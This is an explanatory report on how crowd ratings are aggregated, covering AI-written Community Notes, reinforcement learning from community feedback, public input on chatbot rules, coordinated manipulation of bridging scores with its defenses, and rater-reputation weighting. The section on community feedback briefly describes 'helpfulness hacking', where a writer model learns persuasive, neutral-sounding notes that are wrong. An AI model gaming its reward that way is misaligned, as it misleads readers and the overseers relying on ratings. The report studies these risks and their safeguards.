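All three groups rated the AI notes higher, but the advantage was only about 6 percentage points among raters on the right, compared with 11 to 13 in the other two groups. In Li and Bakker's statistical model, the advantage falls to zero for right-leaning raters with a factor of about 0.55, near the edge of the range that covers most raters.

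Even so, X displayed only 13.1 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to the AI notes' lower exposure. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22. The penalty in the scoring formula holds a note's bridging score closer to zero when the note has fewer ratings.

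Two comparisons support this explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9 percent of the AI notes and 27.0 percent of the human ones. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the rates were 21.6 and 22.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The second comparison is more convincing because it doesn't select notes by their number of ratings, which may depend on how good they are, but it covers only 405 notes.

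Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 needed for display. The recalculated display rates did not differ reliably.

Other comparisons on the same posts were closer. When raters judged both an AI note and a human note, 71.0 percent of the comparisons were ties, 15.8 percent favored the AI note and 13.2 percent favored the human one. On X's own scores, with every post counted equally, the AI note beat the human note in only 46.4 percent of pairs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI notes can match human notes across political lines than that they are better.

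### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

On X, raters choose among finished notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the bridging score to train the writer as well. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it has three steps:

1. A reward model predicts how several different types of rater would rate a draft note.
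2. A program uses these predicted ratings to calculate the bridging score that the note could expect.
3. Training makes drafts with higher expected scores more likely.

Unlike a reward model trained on pooled choices, this one keeps the different types of rater separate until the bridging formula combines their ratings.

CN Grok is the closest existing system. Miller and colleagues write that its training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they don't say whether the reward was a predicted bridging score.

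Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. The running example shows why this could happen. Rewording Output A, the large camp's favorite, so that the small camp accepted it too would raise its bridging score from 0.50 to 1.00. Correcting the dose in Output C would win over the 15 specialists, but raise its score only from 0.90 to 1.00. The rewording would therefore add five times as much to the score as the correction, and the correction would add anything only if the reward model could tell that the dose had been wrong.

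The other risk they describe is that all notes converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. To help raters notice errors, they suggest having one AI system criticize a note while another defends it. Such a debate could help with Output C if it alerted the other 135 raters to the wrong dose.

### Neutral, well-sourced or merely inoffensive

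Raters on X can attach tags that explain their ratings, which gives some evidence of what kind of writing succeeds. Li and Bakker compared the tags on notes written by AI and by humans for the same posts. The first two rows below come from ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the rest from ratings of "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
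| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters preferred the AI notes' tone and sources. The AI notes' sources also scored slightly higher for credibility in an outside rating of news sites. Raters didn't complain more often that the AI notes missed key points, as they probably would have if the notes had merely been inoffensive. But they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, so there is no sign that the AI notes were more accurate. The AI writer also corrected jokes, satire and personal opinions that didn't need a note.

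Li and Bakker gave their writer careful instructions and used ClaimOpinion as a filter, but did not train the writer on bridging scores. The Community Writer is optimized much more strongly for raters' approval. Miller and colleagues report how often its notes succeed, not how often they are accurate, so it is unclear whether stronger optimization makes notes more accurate or only more agreeable.

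An AI writer can also improve its results by choosing easier posts. On the largest feed, the Community Writer's first filter drops 83 percent of posts, including about a quarter of those that later received a helpful note from a person. But R Street found that AI writers do better than people even on political topics, with X displaying 15.8 percent of their political notes, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones.

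### Written suggestions as feedback

A specialist who finds an error can explain it in a written comment, but can do little with a single rating. In X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions written in the first three months, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

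Grok's revisions incorporated 37.7 percent of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgment. Bridging scores generally rose over successive versions, though not steadily, and the gains were larger when a revision incorporated a challenge to a factual claim. In the running example, one specialist could point out the wrong dose and link to the right one, and the next version could correct it without the specialists having to outvote anyone.

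But few of these notes reach the public. Of the versions, 1.8 percent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. Part of the gap comes from counting each version separately. Collaborative notes also had a median of five raters each, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Participants were more polarized than other raters and had rated more notes, an average of 936 each compared with 252. The notes still have to pass the bridging test, but a small group of enthusiasts has much of the influence over how Grok revises them.

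### Public input on a chatbot's rules

Developers have also asked the public what rules a general chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran in 2023. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles.

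The team recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. On Polis, participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' approval rates, as it usually does.

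The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. The lowest selected score was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups would need about 85 percent approval in each to reach it. Of the three outputs in the running example, only Output C, which contains a wrong dose, would have met that threshold.

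The team then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They used bridging only to choose the principles, not to judge the models' answers.

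OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise that did not use bridging. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, and most disagreements were over political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

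No published account describes a general chat model trained on a bridging reward. One practical obstacle is that usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply, whereas a note on X can collect ratings from dozens of people whose past ratings reveal their viewpoints. A developer would have to show the same replies to many raters whose rating histories are known, or predict their ratings as Li and colleagues propose. X also forbids outside developers to train foundation or frontier models on its content.

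## How bridging can be manipulated, and the defenses

Under a plain vote, a group can raise its favorite output's score by adding accounts. Bridging blocks the simplest version of this. In the running example, Output A's bridging score stays at 0.50 no matter how many like-minded accounts the large camp adds.

The model's weak point is that it infers raters' positions only from their past ratings, and on Community Notes people choose which notes to rate. An account can therefore look like a member of the opposing camp if it has rated as that camp does. If the large camp controlled 13 such accounts and used them all to approve Output A, A's approval at −1 would rise from 0 to 21 percent. Its bridging score would then be 0.603, just ahead of Output B's 0.60.

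New accounts have some of this power without having to disguise themselves, because they start out as neutral. Goyal and colleagues point out that a neutral rater looks like the kind of judge whose opinion should count. If the other raters' positions stayed the same, 34 new accounts with positions at zero would also lift A above B.

### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

Selvam and colleagues at Stanford University and X's Community Notes call this "synthetic consensus". They measured how vulnerable X's core model is to it, using the 126.9 million ratings the program had collected by January 2025. They ran everything offline and changed no live notes.

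The simulated attack has two stages. A group's accounts first rate existing notes so that the model places the accounts at different points on the line of disagreement. Then they all support one target note, and the model treats their support as agreement between opponents. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so outsiders can estimate where the model places each rater and note. In the simulation, 100 accounts aimed for positions between −0.5 and 0.5, where most real raters lie. After rating 100 notes each, they were spread between about −0.4 and 0.4.

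The team looked at notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked, and estimated how many more ratings each would need to pass the display threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

| Note's current bridging score | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
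| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 10.7 percent of notes scoring below the median, assumes raters at positions that some real people occupy but the simulated accounts did not reach. With the positions those accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0 percent. Notes already close to the threshold are the most vulnerable, and some of these are probably good notes that too few people have rated. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack of this size.

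Selvam and colleagues tested only the core model, without the safeguards that X has built around it. In their simulation, nobody responds to the attack. On the live site, a note that becomes visible attracts more ratings, which may take it down again. Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. The team searched for the best rating one at a time, which can miss combinations that take less effort. They also gave all the accounts average generosity, although approval from an account with a history of harsh ratings would count for more.

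### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

The same study found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's bridging score. This happens because the model fits a line to the ratings and takes the line's height at zero as the bridging score.

Suppose 20 raters at −0.5 all rate a note "helpful". With penalties of X's usual strength, the model attributes much of this support to viewpoint, so the line slopes down from left to right and its height at zero, which is the note's score, is only about 0.24. If another rater, at −1, also chooses "helpful", the score rises to 0.25. If that rater chooses "not helpful" instead, the new point pulls the left end of the line down and tips the right end up, which raises the score to 0.28.

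There is some logic to this. If the note were a favorite of the left end of the line, the rater furthest left should have liked it most, so the rejection suggests that the note's support depends less on viewpoint. But it also lets someone help a note by pretending to dislike it. Majority voting prevents this because it satisfies May's condition of positive responsiveness. Selvam and colleagues consider the effect arguably undesirable, and say that a rejection is the most effective way to promote a note only in rare cases, when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side. *Needs More Ratings* describes the reverse flaw, in which a "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower its score.

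### Why notes are easier to suppress than to promote

Because bridging requires support from both camps, either camp can lower an output's score by withholding support. Accounts used to promote Output A have to pass as members of the small camp, but accounts used to suppress Output B can vote as members of their own camp. If 26 more accounts at −1 rejected B, its approval there would fall from 60 to 39 percent and its score would drop just below A's 0.50.

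*Needs More Ratings* measured this difference by adding ratings to a reconstruction of X's core model and counting how many notes changed status, among 10,000 that were pending and 10,000 that the core model had published. The figures below are for accounts with an established rating history.

| Coordinated accounts | Pending notes promoted | Published notes suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
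| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| Up to 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| Up to 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

A single hostile account could take down almost a quarter of the published notes, partly because X displays a note soon after it crosses the threshold. In the reconstruction, the notes that X had published had a median score of 0.416, so half of them were barely above the threshold. The reconstruction leaves out several of X's filters and passed only about 60 percent of the notes that the real core model had published, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between promotion and suppression is very wide.

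### A simulation of hostile raters

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, asked what happens when a fraction of all raters act in bad faith. They simulated 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and 1.84 million ratings, matching the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's data. Because they assigned each note a true helpfulness, they could count the model's mistakes, which nobody can do with real notes.

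Even when every rater was honest, the model left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it left only 1.3 percent unpublished, which suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the problem.

The team then added hostile raters, who reject notes that they can see are helpful. Indiscriminate hostile raters do this to any helpful note. When they made up about 12 percent of all raters, every note the model published was unhelpful, even though these raters did not coordinate.

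Coordinated raters can suppress helpful notes on one side of the line by rejecting them and rating everything else honestly. When they made up about 20 percent of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side without harming the other side's notes. Fewer were needed when honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, 5 to 19 percent was enough to suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes.

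X's model filters out bad raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This worked while indiscriminate raters were rare. Once they made up more than about 12 percent of raters, they shifted the verdicts toward their own ratings, so the filter no longer caught them. The filter would also remove specialists who were right but disagreed with more than a third of the verdicts.

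The attackers in the two studies differ. Selvam and colleagues consider a few accounts that disguise their positions to get one note published. Truong and colleagues consider a large share of the community that openly tries to bury a whole category of notes. Twenty percent of X's 1.15 million raters would be about 230,000 people, far more than ten accounts, but the average note in the simulation had 92 ratings, so 20 percent is only about 18 hostile ratings per note. A group that cares about a few notes can supply 20 percent of their ratings with far fewer than 230,000 accounts, because its members choose what to rate.

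In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters reduced the publication rate of targeted notes from about 20 percent to 1 percent. These percentages don't predict how X's full system would behave, because the study used invented raters and judged notes by the model's basic score limits. Truong and colleagues suggest that X could watch for a sudden fall in the number of notes published on one side. But the model also became worse at identifying which side a note was on, so this check would need a separate way to classify notes.

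### Documented attempts on X

The known cases of manipulation on X are attempts to remove notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts rated down 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes, sometimes with identical wording, arguing that no correction was needed. On 84 posts, visible notes disappeared more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and it adds that some of their arguments were correct and some of the corrective notes survived.

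CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found a more open method of manipulation, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts "not helpful". The note lost its helpful status after about 24 hours. CJR found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and a second one.

Neither case proves that the campaign caused the removals, since about 30 percent of displayed notes disappear anyway. Indicator has stronger evidence because it compared the removals with the usual rate. The simulated figures for suppression are also consistent with five accounts having such an effect.

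### The price of an account

Selvam and colleagues estimate that getting a single note past the core model would cost about $30.50. X requires raters to have a phone number from a trusted carrier and an account at least six months old. A cheap prepaid plan in the United States costs $3 a month, so plans for ten accounts cost $30, and ten ratings at 5 cents of labor each add 50 cents.

This estimate doesn't include the work of building a rating history. At the same 5 cents each, 100 ratings from each of the ten accounts would add $50. But a group can use the same accounts against many notes, which lowers the cost per note.

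X could make manipulation harder with stricter identity checks, but these would exclude some legitimate contributors. They may also conflict with anonymity, which protects contributors from retaliation. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content policies, warns that people in repressive countries could be in danger if their identities became known. CAPTCHAs would make each rating take more effort, but they would also slow down honest raters, whose ratings are already scarce.

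Meta has similar account requirements and admits contributors gradually and at random from a waiting list, which makes it harder for a group to enroll all its accounts at once. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had detected no gaming of its program. The Board was not sure that the safeguards are strong enough for the threat, particularly as AI agents make it easier to create and run many accounts. It recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

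### X's checks on who is rating

X also looks for accounts whose ratings match unusually often. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see whether it changes much. This safeguard targets manufactured agreement most directly, because accounts that work together on many notes leave a visible pattern, but it is less useful against accounts that cooperate only once. It could also flag honest people who agree for good reason, such as specialists who keep rejecting the same kind of medical error.

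Another check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, which would be about 1,150 people if X applied it to everyone who has ever rated. If the new score is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings. The check limits the influence of small groups of enthusiasts and of attackers who reuse their accounts heavily. It also delays notes, probably most of all on subjects where a few knowledgeable people do much of the rating.

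X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes more. A camp can't meet this requirement with its own members alone, so the requirement stops an undisguised campaign to promote a note. An attacker who already has accounts on both sides can meet it easily, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that it adds only a few ratings to the number an attack needs. The requirement also delays an honest note that interests mainly one side until enough people on the other side have seen it.

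### Checking scores against solicited ratings

All these checks still let attackers choose which notes to target. X therefore asks a random sample of contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the second score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note. Selvam and colleagues developed this safeguard, and X adopted it before they published their study.

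Suppose X asks 1 percent of raters about a given note. An attacker who wants to have ten accounts in that sample, on average, needs about 1,000, which raises the estimated cost from $30.50 for ten accounts to about $3,000. In general, if X asks a fraction p of raters, the attacker needs 1/p times as many accounts, as long as nobody outside X can influence who is asked.

This check still lets anyone rate any note, but solicited ratings are scarce. *Needs More Ratings* set a minimum of three for grading a note, and in two groups of more than 11,000 notes each, only 5.5 percent of one group and 28.8 percent of the other had that many. A developer that pays annotators already has the same protection, because it decides who judges which output.

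Random sampling does not give minority knowledge more weight. A random sample of the 150 raters would, on average, still be 10 percent specialists, so Output C would still score about 0.90. The check could also block a correct technical note that specialists had sought out and approved if a random sample of contributors found it unconvincing.

### Safeguards against suppression

The solicited score, the minimum from each side and the check on the most active raters can all keep a note from appearing, but none of them brings back a note that hostile raters have removed. They protect against false promotion, while the documented campaigns aimed at suppression. Detecting correlated raters helps against both. X also keeps some notes that qualified at 0.40 on display until they fall below 0.39, but this small margin gives very little protection when hostile raters have up to two weeks before a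 note's status locks.

*Needs More Ratings* proposes a rule designed to resist suppression. The rule publishes a note if its support and opposition on each side are all at least as favorable as those of five notes that X published earlier, and would remain so after one more rating of maximum opposition. It also requires a minimum of support and rejects the note if any note that X judged unhelpful did at least as well on the same measures.

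In simulations, adding this rule to the core model reduced the share of published notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 to 5.6 percent, but raised the share of pending notes that five accounts could promote from 4.0 to 17.7 percent. A stricter version, which also ignores the strongest possible supporting rating, lowered the second figure to 11.9 percent. However, it published fewer extra notes (19,927 instead of 35,945), and its typical lead over X's current system fell from 0.9 hours to 0.17.

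The core model's penalty on note intercepts involves a similar tradeoff. It works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero, so a few coordinated approvals can't publish a new note, but it also holds back honest notes. In the reconstruction, 178,783 notes had ratings good enough to pass but too few of them. Of those old enough to judge, 44 percent received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Goyal and colleagues try to avoid this tradeoff by learning how informative each rater is. This form of reputation weighting needs fewer ratings and also weakens coordinated attacks.

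X could make attacks harder by withholding its rating data, since attackers use the data to work out where the model places people. But researchers used the same public data to find these weaknesses. Selvam and colleagues chose defenses that still work when everyone can read the code and the ratings.

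## Reputation weighting: giving some raters more influence

Reputation weighting uses what a developer knows about raters to decide how much each judgment should count, whereas bridging uses past ratings to work out which side a rater is on. A rater with a weight of 3 affects an average as much as three raters with a weight of 1 each.

The weight can come from four kinds of information:

- Credentials, such as a medical license. The developer can check these before the person has rated anything, but a license doesn't show how carefully someone rates.
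- Accuracy on test items, which are questions with known answers that the developer mixes into ordinary work.
- Self-consistency, meaning that the rater gives the same judgment when the same question comes up again.
- Agreement with other raters, whose judgments take the place of an answer key.

A developer can calculate consistency and agreement from the ratings alone, which makes them cheap, but neither shows directly whether a rater is right.

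### The running example with weighted specialists

Suppose the developer gives each of the 15 specialists a weight of w and every other rater a weight of 1. The specialists approve of Outputs A and B at the same rates as the other raters, so those scores stay at 0.67 and 0.60 whatever w is. Output C, the medical answer with the wrong dose, has 135 approvals from ordinary raters and none from specialists, so its score is 135 / (135 + 15w).

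| Weight per specialist | A | B | C | First place | First place with bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.95 | C | C |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 | C | C |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | A | C |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 | A | B |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 | A | B |

C, the answer with the wrong dose, falls below A once w exceeds 4.5 and below B once w exceeds 6. Weighting alone therefore moves C out of first place, but A, the large camp's favorite, then ranks first. Bridging lowers A's score to 0.50 and keeps B's at 0.60, provided the specialists in each camp approve of B at the usual 60 percent rate. With both methods and a weight above 6, B ranks first. At a weight of 5, adding bridging returns C to first place because it lowers A's score but not C's.

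### Accuracy on test items

Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent and the developer knows how accurate each of them is. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and each rater is equally accurate on both, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a rater who is right a share a of the time has this weight:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five raters like the second. At 50 percent the weight is zero, and at 10 percent it is −2.20, so the rule counts that rater's approval as a vote against the output.

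A general test may give specialists too little credit for what only they know. If they score 99 percent and other raters score 90 percent, the formula gives specialists 2.1 times the weight of the others. Output C then scores 0.81 and still comes first. A test of dosing questions would separate the two groups much better, but the developer would have to know in advance that most raters get doses wrong.

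Someone also has to establish the correct answers to the test questions, and short tests are imprecise. On a 20-item test, a rater whose true accuracy is 90 percent will score from 80 to 100 percent about 19 times in 20. A test on tone or humor would only reward raters for sharing the developer's preferences.

### Dawid–Skene: estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was the compiling of patient records. Applied to raters, the method has four steps:

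1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and count how often each rater gives each label to items of each true type. The resulting table is the rater's confusion matrix. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, a perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label. To do this, multiply how common the label is by each rater's chance of responding as they did if that label were the truth.
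4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose half of all answers are good. One rater, who is right 90 percent of the time, rejects an answer, and two raters, who are each right 60 percent of the time, approve it. The probability of these three ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is bad and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is good. The answer is therefore 80 percent likely to be bad, although most of the raters approved it. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that once the method has produced its estimates, this calculation amounts to a weighted vote.

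The method detects a consistently wrong rater because their labels keep disagreeing with the labels other raters support. The large numbers in that rater's confusion matrix then lie off the diagonal, and step 3 counts their approvals as evidence that an answer is bad, so someone who has mixed up the two buttons can be as informative as a careful rater.

#### How specialists lose weight for being right

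*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model assumes raters behave the same way throughout, their errors are independent, and their response to an item depends only on its true label. Hidden errors break the last assumption. An answer with an obvious flaw and one with a wrong dose are both bad, but most raters catch only the obvious flaw.

Suppose the 150 raters judge 100 answers, of which 60 are good, 30 are obviously bad and 10 contain an error that only the specialists see. Every rater judges 90 percent of the other 90 answers correctly. The majority vote labels the 10 answers with hidden errors as good, which makes 70 "good" answers. Measured against these labels, ordinary raters seem to recognize 91 percent of the "good" answers and specialists only 77 percent.

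In the next round, a specialist's rejection therefore counts for only 58 percent as much as anyone else's. The 10 labels stay wrong in this and later rounds because the 135 raters who approved those answers appear to be more accurate than the specialists. If a developer used such estimates to halve the specialists' weight in an average, Output C's score would rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

Known answers can prevent this if they include the kind of error that most raters miss. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labeled items to set the starting estimates for two language models acting as raters. It also assumed that each rater is right more often than wrong. With only two raters, the ratings alone can't show which one is wrong when they disagree.

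### Crowd-BT and raters who are reliably wrong

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), does the same for pairwise choices. It adds a number q to the Bradley–Terry model for each rater. This is the probability that the rater reports the preference that the shared scores would produce, instead of its opposite. If p is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that a rater chooses A over B, the model becomes:

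P(this rater prefers A to B) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

When A leads by two points, p is 88 percent. A rater with a q of 0.9 then chooses A 80 percent of the time, one with 0.5 half the time, and one with 0.1 20 percent of the time. The model estimates the scores and every rater's q together. If a rater keeps choosing outputs that score lower based on the other raters' choices, a q below one half fits the data best, and each of that rater's choices then counts in favor of the output they rejected.

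Reversing all the scores in the formula and replacing every q with 1 − q gives the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether most raters are right or most are reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, using a related formula that multiplies the score difference by a trust value that can be positive, zero or negative. They compared starting training with large random scores and starting with all scores equal, and counted how often the learned scores pointed in the right direction in 200 simulated runs.

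| Simulated raters | Random starting scores | Equal starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With equal starting scores and equal trust, the first training step counts every rater the same, so the majority determines which way the scores move. Later steps raise the trust of every rater who agrees with the majority. In simulations of every possible mixture of ten raters, the method was right about 99 percent of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It identifies reversed raters well, but only by assuming that the majority is right.

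The method also works better against raters who consistently reverse their answers than against those who do so selectively. A simulated rater who reversed only some answers ended up with a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the method discounted their choices instead of reversing them.

Reversing raters' votes is dangerous when the raters disagree about taste. Hosseini and colleagues assume that one true set of scores exists, but a smaller camp that disagrees with a larger one on most pairs looks just like a group of reversed raters. If the method gave the small camp in the running example negative trust, it would count the camp's 50 rejections of Output A as approvals. This would hurt the minority more than a plain vote, in which it is only outnumbered.

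### Quality-sensitive matrix factorization

The Community Notes model subtracts the effect of viewpoint and then lets every rater influence a note's score equally. Goyal and colleagues add a weight for each rater, ρ_u, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to a note's quality:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

This method is called quality-sensitive matrix factorization. It is the same as the original model when every rater's weight, ρ_u, is 1. The weights can't be negative, so the method can ignore a rater but can't reverse their ratings.

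To estimate the weight, the program takes a rater's past ratings, subtracts the average level, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint, and compares what remains with the notes' scores. If these adjusted ratings rise and fall as much as the scores do, the weight is 1. If they move half as much, it is about 0.5, and if they are unrelated to the scores, it is close to zero. With the notes' viewpoint factors held fixed, the program then recalculates each note's score:

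i_n = sum of (ρ_u × adjusted rating) / (sum of ρ_u² + penalty)

The method alternates between estimating the raters' weights and estimating the other quantities for five rounds. A penalty keeps each weight near 1 until the ratings provide evidence for a different value, so new raters start with ordinary influence.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings, which about 412,000 people gave to 365,000 notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most weights stayed close to 1, but the lowest 1 percent of raters had weights of 0.48 or less, and the highest 1 percent had weights of 1.45 or more.

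To check that the weights reflect more than chance, the team split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated the person's sensitivity to quality from each. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. The weights are therefore fairly reliable only for people with many ratings.

#### Why weighting by predictability favors partisans

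A simpler method would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. Statisticians often give more weight to less variable measurements because they usually carry more information. But in Community Notes, the most predictable raters include pure partisans, whose ratings follow entirely from their viewpoint, and people who rate every note "helpful". Thoughtful raters whose opinions don't fit on a single spectrum would lose influence because they are harder to predict.

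Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights from the real data and found that the weights rose sharply with a rater's distance from the political center. The weights from their own method are almost unrelated to that distance (correlation −0.075) and average 0.98 on one side of the center and 1.01 on the other. This works because the program removes the effect of viewpoint before it measures how well a rater tracks quality.

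#### Fewer ratings for the same accuracy

The team tested how quickly each model's score settles, using notes from October 2024 that eventually had at least 200 ratings. They drew small samples of a note's ratings and compared the resulting score with the same model's score a few days later. The new model needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than the original to reach the same accuracy. The reduction was 27 percent where the original needed 20 ratings and 40 percent where it needed 160.

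This test used each model's own later score as the standard, so it would not expose a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer. The team therefore also simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. When 30 percent of the simulated raters ignored quality, the new model's squared error was 0.143, against 0.194 for the original. When no raters ignored quality, the two models' errors were nearly the same. These simulations had no well-informed minority, since every rater either responded normally to quality or ignored it.

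#### Coordinated attacks

In one test, the team replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with ratings that were partisan, random or always "helpful". These raters' average weight fell to between 0.46 and 0.63, while honest raters' average weight stayed at 1 or slightly higher.

Coordinated attackers with good records are harder to stop. The team formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters, with each group drawn from one side, and had every group reject highly rated notes from the other side. They then measured displacement, the average squared change in the scores of the targeted notes. Displacement was smaller than in the original model by 8 percent for groups of 10, 29 percent for groups of 20, 39 percent for groups of 40 and 31 percent for groups of 80. Because displacement squares each change, the typical change in a score shrank by only about 4 to 22 percent, which means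 the weights left most of the attack's effect in place.

#### What happens to an expert

Goyal and colleagues consider whether their weight rewards conformity. They reply that the viewpoint term accounts for ideological disagreement, and that an expert who spots a flaw will gain a high weight once later ratings confirm it. That requires the other raters to come to agree with the expert, which may happen if someone posts a correction and word spreads. If the 135 ordinary raters never learn about the wrong dose, C keeps its high score and each specialist's rejection lowers that specialist's weight.

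Even in the best case, the weights are too small to help. If all 15 specialists had a weight of 1.45 and everyone else had 1, a weighted average would give Output C 0.86, far above the other two outputs. The developer could relax the penalty to allow larger differences in weight, but this would make the estimates noisier.

### Learning expertise while training a model

Dawid–Skene needs several labels for each item, which developers seldom collect. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this requirement by estimating raters' expertise while they train a language model on the labels. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

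P(label) = β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels and β is the rater's expertise, from 0 (pure guessing) to 1. If a rater's labels often match what the model has learned from everyone else, β rises and their labels influence training more.

The team tested the method on four public collections of labels from real people. In three of them the raters varied widely in accuracy, and the team widened the spread by keeping only the best and worst. In the collection that asks whether Wikipedia comments are personal attacks, the smaller of two models reached these accuracies when it trained on every rater's label for each comment:

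| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All labels, equal weight | 84.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 91.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% |
| Correct labels | 96.3% |

With only one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for equal weights. In the fourth collection, where the trained raters were about equally good, REALM made no difference.

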